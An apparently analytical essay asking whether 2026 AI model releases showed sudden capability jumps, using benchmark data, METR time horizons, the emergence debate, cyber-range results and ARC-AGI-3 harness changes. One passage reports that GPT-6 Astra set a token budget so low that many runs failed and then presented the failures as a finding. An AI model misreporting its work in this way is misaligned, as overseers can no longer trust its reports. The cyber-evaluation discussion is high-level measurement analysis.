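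Scores on other coding tests changed by very different amounts between Sol and Astra. The DeepSWE score barely changed, from 72.7% to 74.1%, while the Terminal-Bench 4.0 score rose from 37.3% to 57.9%. The largest gain was on Terminal-Bench Science, from 22.4% to 64.6%, a sixfold increase in the odds of success. Anthropic's models made a similar gain on that test, from 21.4% for Fable 5 to 52.6% for Fable 5.1. These two gains come closest to a sharp jump in the coding results, and in both cases the older model already solved more than one task in five.

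### Time horizons

METR's time horizons could reveal a jump on longer tasks that ordinary coding tests miss. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the 50% horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later.

The point estimates show the horizon growing 2.4-fold from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true change could be almost nothing or more than 13-fold. A horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would have reached about eight hours by the release of Opus 4.6, well inside the interval. Even a 2.4-fold increase would not be a sharp jump. Under the simple version of METR's curve, it multiplies the odds of success on every task by 2.4, so a 2% success rate with Opus 4.5 would rise to just under 5% with Opus 4.6.

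The intervals are wide because long tasks are few and hard to time. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a single model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If such an error shifted two models' horizons by the same factor, it would cancel out of the ratio between them, but the random error in each horizon would remain.

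The same multiple in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little added ability, while the same tenfold rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires much more. This effect can't explain the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which lies well above that 2-to-30-minute range.

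In November 2026, METR published new measurements and reported that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures, as reported by The Information. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. As a rough check, growth from 12 hours in February to 40 in September is one doubling every four months. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, but they look like very fast, steady growth with no obvious break at Astra.

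The models did much worse on the tasks in the new set that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI had similarly found that the measures showing accelerating progress were mostly in programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer and developers can train models on the result.

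Performance on day-to-day work appears to lag even further. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the longer horizons from general benchmark scores, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but only a large error would eliminate the gap.

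### Computer use and browsing

In computer-use tests, a model looks at a screen and operates the mouse and keyboard. Models have quickly become better at finding the right thing to click. On ScreenSpot, which tests this skill, Opus 4.6 scored 83% and Mythos Preview scored 93%. On the related ScreenSpot-Pro, Sol scored 76.9% and Astra scored 92.7%.

Performance on complete tasks improved less. On OSWorld 2.0, which gives credit for partly finished work, the score rose from 65.7% for Sol to 72.6% for Astra. OpenAI estimates that the time per task fell from about 75 minutes to 40, which users might well notice more than the seven-point gain in score.

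Web research scores rose only slightly because they had little room left to improve. On BrowseComp, where a model has to find obscure facts online, Mythos Preview scored 86.9% against 83.7% for Opus 4.6, and Astra scored 91.5% against 90.4% for Sol. thezvi notes that Mythos Preview needed 4.9 times fewer tokens than Opus 4.6, but each token cost five times as much.

In OpenAI's results, the jump looks larger on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows by the software company Zapier. Sol scored 18.1% and Astra 41.4%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own version and got 60% for Sol and 69% for Astra. The odds of success tripled in OpenAI's results but rose by half in Artificial Analysis's. Sol's low starting score therefore depends heavily on how the tester sets up and grades the tasks.

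None of these families started near zero. The closest case in OpenAI's results is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, where the score rose from 7.8% to 99.9%, though the settings changed between the two results. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that over several releases within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

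### Why developers noticed a sudden change

Many developers felt that coding agents went from frustrating to usable within a few months around the end of 2025. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*, a self-published account, places the fastest gains in November and December. It lists time horizons of about three and a half hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, both from November.

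Test scores from the same period show a much less abrupt change. According to OpenAI, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. By then the test was a poor measure, with little room left for higher scores, and it may have missed part of the improvement. But a modest gain can also change what people do, because delegating a task is a yes-or-no decision and a small improvement can be enough to change the answer.

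Suppose a job takes a developer an hour. Explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 45 minutes, and if the agent fails, the developer has to do the job anyway. With a success rate of p, delegation takes 45 + 60 × (1 − p) minutes on average, so it saves time only if p is above 75%. At 74.9%, the developer loses a few seconds per job on average, and at 80.9%, the developer saves about three and a half minutes.

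Saving three and a half minutes per job makes little difference. The saving grows when people begin to trust the agent and check its work less. If explaining and checking take only 15 minutes, the same 80.9% agent saves more than half an hour per job, although more of its mistakes will go unnoticed. Habits could therefore change suddenly without a sudden change in the model, but only if many jobs had similar break-even points or developers copied one another. Otherwise, people would hand over one kind of work after another, and the change would look gradual.

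Reports about later models fit this account. Anthropic's staff said they could give Mythos Preview an engineering goal and leave it to work, which they could not do with earlier Opus models, but when they watched it closely, its slowness cancelled most of the benefit. In September, the newsletter Latent Space placed GPT-6 Astra among a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers" after using more than 20 billion tokens in early access. Enthusiasts announced a new threshold in December, April and September, which suggests that models became good enough for different jobs at different times more than it suggests one big leap.

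Such reports are weak evidence of how large a jump was. Anthropic's staff were judging their own company's product, and early-access users choose what to try. The software around the model often changes too. OpenAI updated its Codex coding tool alongside Astra, so users would have experienced the combined effect.

### Uneven gains from Sol to Astra

Early coverage said Astra only matched its predecessor, Sol, on Artificial Analysis's general index, which combines many tests into one score. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reported the firm's initial finding of "similar performance" with fewer tokens. OpenAI's launch figures were also close, at 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol on version 4.1.1 of the index.

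The tie ended on September 9, when Artificial Analysis put Astra at 53 on its general index, six points ahead of Sol and level with Fable 5.1. The firm must have changed the index in the meantime, since Fable 5.1 had 65.7 in OpenAI's figures and 53 in these. Astra's lead over Sol on the firm's coding index also grew, from two points to seven. So whether Astra was a clear advance on the general index depended on which tests the index contained at the time.

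The claim that Astra scored lower than Sol on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, is less well supported. OpenAI's launch results list 57.2% for Astra and no score for Sol, and the written analysis by Artificial Analysis doesn't mention the test. In OpenAI's comparison, Astra did score below the three Claude models, which scored between 63.6% and 65.0%.

Some scores fell. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 68% on DeepSWE, down from Sol's 72%, although OpenAI had found a slight rise. Astra also scored about 45 rating points lower than Sol on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks. On the usual rating scale, that means graders would prefer Sol's work in about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, and may have stopped too early. It scored about 90 points higher than Sol on a different test, which simulates projects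 lasting several weeks.

Mathematics accounts for much of Astra's overall advance. Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's combined index, compared with 162 for Sol. Lee's breakdown of the index in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also uneven. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 difficult tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. Astra came first overall, but the researchers judged it bad at software engineering. The best score rose from 12% to 19.3% within a month of the test's launch, but the 12% belonged to Anthropic's Opus 5.5, so this wasn't a step between generations of one company's models. Safety filters also blocked some models from attempting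 certain tasks, which lowered their scores for reasons unrelated to ability.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tried a more direct measure by giving models its own staff's work, including designing graphics, planning research and analyzing data. Graders used the standards Epoch applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score in the October round, at 65%.

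The 65% figure is the share of requirements met, not the share of tasks completed. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models being tested.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November round, again, none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. If the rounds are comparable, Anthropic's new model scored about 17 points higher than its predecessor, while OpenAI's did not improve. Neither company's new model finished more tasks than its predecessor.

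The models had partial successes. Two Claude models matched a contractor's standard at analyzing a data center. Epoch AI had removed the task of making basic charts before the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over other work in the same way, after correcting a model's output until it is good enough.

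## Can steady improvement look like a sudden jump?

Researchers were arguing about sudden jumps years before the 2026 models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They compared models of different sizes, not successive releases. On their graphs, performance on tasks that require an emergent ability stays close to random guessing as models grow, then rises well above it. They said that extending the trend from small models would not have predicted the rise.

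Arithmetic was a typical example. On a test of short sums and products, GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For Google's LaMDA models, the jump came at 68 billion. People can also misread a run of failures. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and without the major design changes they had proposed.

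Wei and colleagues noted that such graphs may hide gradual improvement. If a grader accepts only an exact answer, many small improvements can build up before whole answers start to come out right. They checked six tasks using the loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct text. The loss was already improving in small models whose scores had not yet risen. But they did not think scoring explained every jump, because some occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. They also could not use the loss to predict the model size at which a score would rise sharply.

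### The mirage argument

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made scoring the main explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Their model starts from a loss that falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

loss = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative

The probability p that the model gets one token right is e^(−loss), which also rises smoothly. If an answer has L tokens and the grader requires all of them, then

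accuracy = p^L

If a model's answer has five digits, each one token, the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 0.5 as the chance of getting each digit right (p) rises from 50% to 90%. The share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 59%, and most of that increase comes after p passes 70%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they required exact answers of four or five digits, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct an answer, the improvement was smooth. Testing on more problems also showed that even the smallest models were above chance. A model that is right once in 1,000 attempts will score zero on a 100-problem test about nine times out of ten.

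For classification tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues pointed to a different distortion in multiple-choice grading, which gives full marks if the correct option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise. On a question with two options, raising the correct option's probability from 49% to 51% moves the score from 0 to 1. LaMDA's apparent jumps disappeared when they rescored its answers with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities themselves.

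Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That figure would mean less if most of the tests used those rules anyway, so the rescored outputs are better evidence. Schaeffer's team also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of any, just by choosing a sharp enough measure.

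Gaps between models can also make steady improvement look sudden. The two largest GPT-3 models in the study had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold difference, so even a gradual rise between those sizes would look like a single step. A developer's successive releases are also widely spaced points on a curve, and the public seldom sees the models in between.

### A task with 32 steps

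The same formula applies to an agent if steps take the place of tokens. An attack with L steps, each of which succeeds with probability p, succeeds as a whole with probability p^L. For 32 steps, the results are:

| Reliability per step | Full success |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

The 10-point rise from 80% to 90% barely changes the full success rate, but the 8-point rise from 90% to 98% increases it sharply, from about 3% to 52%.

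Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how long a task a model can complete. The number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 98% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 34 steps. At 99%, it has the same chance of finishing about 69 steps, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task it can manage. A developer could therefore see smaller and smaller gains on single-step tests while the length of task its models can finish keeps doubling.

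AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones, provides a rough check of the formula. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. If every step is equally hard and the first failure ends an attempt, those averages imply about 95.3% and 97.6% reliability per step. The formula predicts full success rates of 22% and 46%, or about seven full solves in the models' 20 combined attempts, but they managed three. A shortfall that large would happen by chance about one time in twenty, but it would also happen if the later steps were harder.

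Even so, the change between the two models may have been small. Under the calculation's assumptions, the error rate per step fell by about half, from 4.7% to 2.4%, which is a real improvement but not a new ability.

### When steps depend on one another

The formula assumes that each step has the same chance of success whatever happened before it, and that the model never corrects an error. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for the calculation, then show by experiment that the first is false.

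Researchers gave models a list of words with a number attached to each. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had the correct total in fewer than half its runs. Its average accuracy per turn can't have been much above 95%, so it must have become less reliable as it went on.

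The decline came partly from the growing length of the text and partly from the model's own mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted false totals into the record of earlier turns, the model made more new errors, and this happened in larger models too. Models trained to reason in writing before answering did not have this problem. Without such reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed to complete even four additions in a single turn, whereas R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed more than 100. So a change in training can produce a large jump between two closely related models without any increase in size. However, these were trivial additions, and the results are weak evidence of how many steps of a hacking attack either model could complete.

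Recovery from errors has the opposite effect. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time, but notices and repairs four out of five of its errors. Only 2% of steps then end in failure, so the model completes the 32-step task 52% of the time, compared with 3% without recovery. A new model could make this jump by learning to check its work, even if its first attempt at each step were no better than before. Recovery seems to have improved in earlier generations. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports, based on a review of failed runs, that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

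The formula can also fail when one step is much harder than the rest. Suppose a model has 99% reliability on each of the first 31 steps but only 2% on the last, which gives it a full success rate of 1.5%. If a successor raises reliability on the last step to 70% and changes nothing else, full success rises to 51%. Making all the other steps perfectly reliable instead would have raised it only to 2%.

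Partial credit wouldn't reveal much in this case, because the average number of completed steps would rise only from 26.5 to 27.0. Smooth scoring gives early warning when improvement is spread over many steps, but it can miss a change in the one step that blocks everything else.

### Failure per minute of human work

Most real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measures a task's length by the time a human would need to do it. In the simplest version, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of that time. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% time horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that succeeds on half of all one-day tasks would succeed on a quarter of two-day tasks.

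Ord found that this fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did. He took it as a hint that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents recovered poorly from mistakes.

A jump looks very different under the two curves. The table below shows this for one task as a developer's models improve, starting with a model whose 50% horizon is a tenth of the task's length. The last row uses METR's curve with the same slope as before, so each doubling of the horizon doubles the odds of success.

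| Horizon as a share of task length | 1/10 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 4/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with a constant failure rate | 0.1% | 3% | 18% | 42% |
| Success on METR's curve | 9% | 17% | 29% | 44% |

Both rows cover three doublings of the horizon and end at nearly the same success rate. With a constant failure rate, the model goes from almost never completing the task to completing it nearly half the time. On METR's curve, the model already succeeded about one time in eleven before the doublings.

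The simplest version of Ord's idea, a constant failure rate, does not fit the data well. It implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but METR found that it was only a sixth to a quarter as long. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had persuaded him by fitting curves that allow the risk of failure to change during a task and finding that, for every model, the risk fell as the task went on.

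*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such curves can't support that conclusion, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the risk of failure is constant within every task, but half the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 100 minutes. Nearly all the successes on two-hour tasks then come from the easier half, so the average risk per minute looks lower for long tasks even though the risk doesn't fall during any of them.

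Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were unanimous, meaning that a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. They would have expected about 60% if the runs had been independent. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that a task must be about 2.3 times shorter for a model to have a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row rather than once. In Zhao's model, the task would have to be four times shorter if the failure rate were constant, and no shorter if every task were either always solved or never solved. The models' actual behavior seems to fall between these two cases.

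For five leading models in the older of METR's two data releases, Zhao found evidence that the risk of failure doesn't stay constant or fall as a task goes on. The risk may rise as errors accumulate, as it did in the running-total experiment, or tasks may get harder faster than the time humans need for them grows. Either would make success on a single task change more abruptly than METR's average curve suggests. The finding depends on several assumptions that can't be verified from the data, including that runs started at different times fail independently. In the newer release, it also depends on how METR obtained the human times.

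### Why one task can flip while a test set moves slowly

Even for tasks with no clear steps, difficulty affects whether an improvement is visible. Suppose a new model multiplies the odds of success on every task by 100. If its predecessor solved a task 1% of the time, the new model solves it about 50% of the time. On a harder task, the success rate rises from 0.001% to 0.1%, and the task still looks impossible in any test of normal size. The improvement is equally large in both cases, but only the first task was close enough to being solved for the gain to show.

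A set of varied tasks averages over these differences. The five tasks below are invented, and the odds rise 100-fold on each of them.

| Task | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| B | 0.1% | 9% |
| C | 1% | 50% |
| D | 10% | 92% |
| E | 90% | 99.9% |
| Average | 20% | 50% |

The average rises from 20% to 50%, which is only a fourfold increase in the odds. Task A is still too hard to contribute to the average, and Task E had almost no room to improve. Someone who saw only the average would greatly underestimate how much the odds changed on each task.

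Someone who tested only Task D would get the opposite impression. In a dozen attempts each, the older model could plausibly fail every time and the newer one succeed every time. That result shows that the newer model can now do one particular task, whereas the average shows how many tasks of different difficulties it can do.

Averages can also hide changes in performance completely. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes how, as models grow, scores on questions of one difficulty can fall before they rise, while scores on questions of another difficulty rise before they fall. The average of the two can show no progress.

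### Zero Energy and FrontierCyber

From OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, results on Zero Energy, a single network built by AISI, jumped from no success to complete success. The score on FrontierCyber's 226 varied tasks rose only moderately between the same two models.

A single large improvement could explain both results. In the invented tasks above, a 100-fold gain on each task produced a fourfold gain in the odds for the set, close to the 3.5-fold gain on FrontierCyber. If Zero Energy was slightly too hard for Sol and well within Astra's reach, the result would not require a special leap in attacking networks. A modest improvement per step might also be enough. If Zero Energy needed 32 equal steps, raising per-step reliability from 95% to 99% would raise the chance of completing them all from 19% to 72%, and a slightly larger rise would make 11 successes in 11 runs fairly likely. However,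 AISI planted no route through the network, so nobody can count the steps in advance.

FrontierCyber's difficulty tiers offer some support for this explanation. Sol did about equally well on Easy and Medium tasks, but Astra improved far more on the Easy ones. Sol may have been close to solving many of the Easy tasks it failed but far from solving many of the Medium ones. This is a guess, because Irregular doesn't report how often each model would solve each task over many runs.

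Task length alone doesn't explain the contrast well. Irregular had found that Sol's performance got worse on tasks that required logical consistency over a long time, which might suggest that Astra would gain most on long attacks. But the odds of success on CyScenarioBench's long scenarios rose 3.9-fold, hardly more than on FrontierCyber. Both benchmarks average over varied tasks, so the contrast may depend more on whether a result covers one task or many.

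The jump could have other explanations. Astra may have improved more at attacking company networks than at breaking into individual products. A single obstacle on Zero Energy may have stopped Sol every time, in which case the jump reflects one skill. AISI and Irregular also used different budgets and software around the models, and AISI's misconfigured router may have removed steps that would have stopped Astra as well. A fairer comparison would need several networks of varying difficulty, with enough runs on each to estimate a success rate. If Astra's gain is general, it should succeed in every run on some networks where Sol always fails, while success rates on the easiest and hardest networks should hardly change.

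### A smooth cause with a sudden outcome

Some descriptions of the 2023 argument overstate what the experiments showed. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, quotes Schaeffer as saying that the mirage of emergent abilities "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Applied to Zero Energy, that would suggest AISI could have made the jump disappear by using a different metric.

Steady improvement could have looked like a sudden jump in AISI's results. If AISI had recorded how far Sol and earlier models got through the network, the scores might have risen gradually, much as partial credit on ExploitBench showed progress before any model could run its own code. Such evidence would count against the idea that something changed abruptly inside the model, but it would not change the fact that one model never took control of the network and the next always did.

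The choice of measure is fairly arbitrary for a sum. Someone who wants to know how well a model has learned arithmetic can reasonably count correct digits, since four right out of five is better than none. For an attack, the full success rate often measures what people care about. An intruder who completes 31 of 32 steps may still not have the research data the attack was meant to steal. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It interprets Schaeffer and colleagues as objecting only to calling an ability emergent, in the sense of unpredictable, when another measure makes it predictable, and not to all-or-nothing measures as such.

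Some harm occurs even when the whole task isn't completed. An intruder who fails to reach the research data may still steal passwords along the way, and a model that writes fraudulent messages does harm with each message. In such cases, a smooth score is also the better measure of harm, and an all-or-nothing score can make a gradual increase in danger look sudden. An evaluator therefore needs to know which partial results are harmful before choosing a score.

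Retries can bring the jump forward by a model generation, though they don't remove it. An attacker with 20 independent attempts at the 32-step task has about a 2% chance of at least one success when reliability per step is 80%, a 50% chance at 90%, and near certainty at 98%. For an attacker with only one attempt, the large rise comes between 90% and 98%.

The debate about emergence is not settled. Other scientists told Quanta Magazine that the 2023 work did not fully dispel the idea, and *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found thresholds on two multiple-choice exams that remained even when performance was scored on a smooth scale. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues had themselves allowed for some genuine discontinuities. Berti and colleagues argue that emergence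 in the physics sense depends on how a system reorganizes internally, so an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Whichever side is right, the outcome matters for a release decision, because a model that compromises a network does the same harm even if its underlying skill grew slowly.

A smooth measure is most valuable for prediction, since an evaluator can follow it while the full success rate is still zero. But a small error in predicting per-step reliability can make the forecast of full success poor. Suppose an evaluator expects the next model to reach 98% reliability per step. If that estimate is off by up to one percentage point, the success rate on the full 32-step task could be anywhere from 38% to 72%. If reliability turns out two points lower than expected, the success rate would be 27%. The forecast also depends on no single step being much harder than the rest.

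## How much of a jump can the test setup create?

All of these calculations assume that both models took the same test. But evaluators often change the harness, the token budget or the scoring rules between models, which can raise a score as much as a new model does. In the best documented example, the top score on the puzzle-game test ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 99.9% in September, partly because of a different harness.

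### The games and the scoring formula

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and keeps the other 55 fully private for a competition.

Each game is a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. Each turn, the player sees the grid, then presses a key, clicks a cell or undoes the last move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by trying things. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of about ten members of the public could finish every level the first time they saw it.

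The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. For each level it completes,

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions taken by the median person who finished the level, and a is the number taken by the model. Only moves in the game count as actions, as ARC Prize's documentation explains, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the first level is worth a fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third.

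The benchmark score is an average over all games, not a success rate. A score of 25% could mean that a model finished a quarter of the games with human efficiency, or that it finished all of them but took twice as many actions as people do.

Squaring makes the same proportional gain in efficiency worth many more points near human performance than far from it. A model that cuts its actions on a level by a fifth, from 1.25 times the human number to the human number, gains 36 points on that level (from 64% to 100%). The same proportional cut, from five times the human number to four times, gains about two points. Steady improvement in efficiency would therefore make scores rise slowly at first and then sharply.

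The formula penalizes below-human efficiency heavily, but a model with half of human efficiency still gets a quarter of the credit. A forum critic, momom2, therefore goes too far in arguing that the formula comes close to a yes-or-no measure of matching the best human. The formula also can't explain much of the rise from near zero, because the early models mostly failed to finish levels.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 recorded games to describe those failures. The models often noticed what a key did but didn't work out the rule behind it. They also mistook new games for Tetris or Breakout. In one game, Opus 4.7 won the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then kept that theory on the second level and never recovered. ARC Prize later observed that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.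 Most of the rise must therefore have come from finishing more levels.

### From below 1% to 62.7% on one harness

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same short prompt and no tools. A model's visible replies carry over from one turn to the next, but its private reasoning doesn't. The scores below are from the semi-private games, run with this harness. Each column lists models from oldest to newest, but models in the same row aren't matched by date.

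| OpenAI | Score | Anthropic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Opus 5 | 30.2% |

The test has 55 games, so completing one at median human efficiency adds 1.8 points. GPT-5.5's score is equivalent to completing about a quarter of a game at that efficiency, Sol's to about four games and Astra's to about 34. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* notes that Sol was the first leading model ARC Prize had verified as solving a whole game.

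The last step in Anthropic's column best fits the definition of a sharp jump. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported the 1.5% score at the start of June, and its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported the 30.2% score less than eight weeks later. Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had beaten before, so the gain did not come only from playing the same levels more efficiently. ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder, and put Anthropic's separate Fable models at around 20%. The jump from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 was therefore larger than the gap between Opus 5 and the Fable models.

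Sol to Astra was a bigger rise in points, but 7.8% is a borderline case of a near-zero start.

### What two settings did for an unchanged model

Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI because the model had already beaten much longer video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to how the official harness handled memory.

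After every action, the harness deleted Sol's private reasoning. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans that had led to those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages, so Sol also lost its record of early moves.

OpenAI changed both settings. Retained reasoning keeps the private reasoning in the conversation. Compaction replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary instead of dropping them. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and Codex.

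On the 25 public games, the same Sol model scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with the two settings, which also cut its output tokens to about a sixth. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

The 38.3% is for the public games only and can't be compared with Opus 5's 30.2%, which comes from the semi-private games and the official harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless compared the two figures directly. Scores on one set also can't be reliably converted into scores on the other. ARC Prize's April paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but its current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set. Sol's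 official scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the April paper's description.

### How much of Astra's score came from the harness

When Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it with both setups on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the second setup the Provider Adapter harness, which retains reasoning and uses compaction, as OpenAI's July setup did.

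| Semi-private games | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | no published score |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra's score of 99.9% is 92 points higher than Sol's 7.8%. When both models use the standard harness, the gap is 55 points. The other 37 points appear only when the harness changes as well.

The model's contribution depends on which harness stays fixed, so it isn't necessarily 55 points. With the Provider Adapter for both models, the jump would be 99.9% minus Sol's missing score. We can only guess that score from the public games, where the two settings almost tripled Sol's result, adding 25 points. Almost tripling Sol's 7.8% gives about 22%, while adding 25 points gives about 33%. So the jump on the Provider Adapter would be 67 to 77 points.

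So the new model probably accounts for 55 to 77 of the 92 points. The headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is right about the last 37 points but misleading about the whole jump, since similar settings left Sol far below 99.9%. The estimate assumes that OpenAI's July setup worked much like the Provider Adapter and that the standard harness didn't change between the tests of Sol and Astra. ARC Prize also reports single runs instead of averages, so a difference of a few points could be chance.

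The harness mattered most when Astra reasoned least. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At low reasoning effort, changing the harness raised a single model's score by 80 points. Oddly, the model scored higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning. This may be because a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking into its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps.

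Retained memory also saved work. Among the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

### Which harness is fair?

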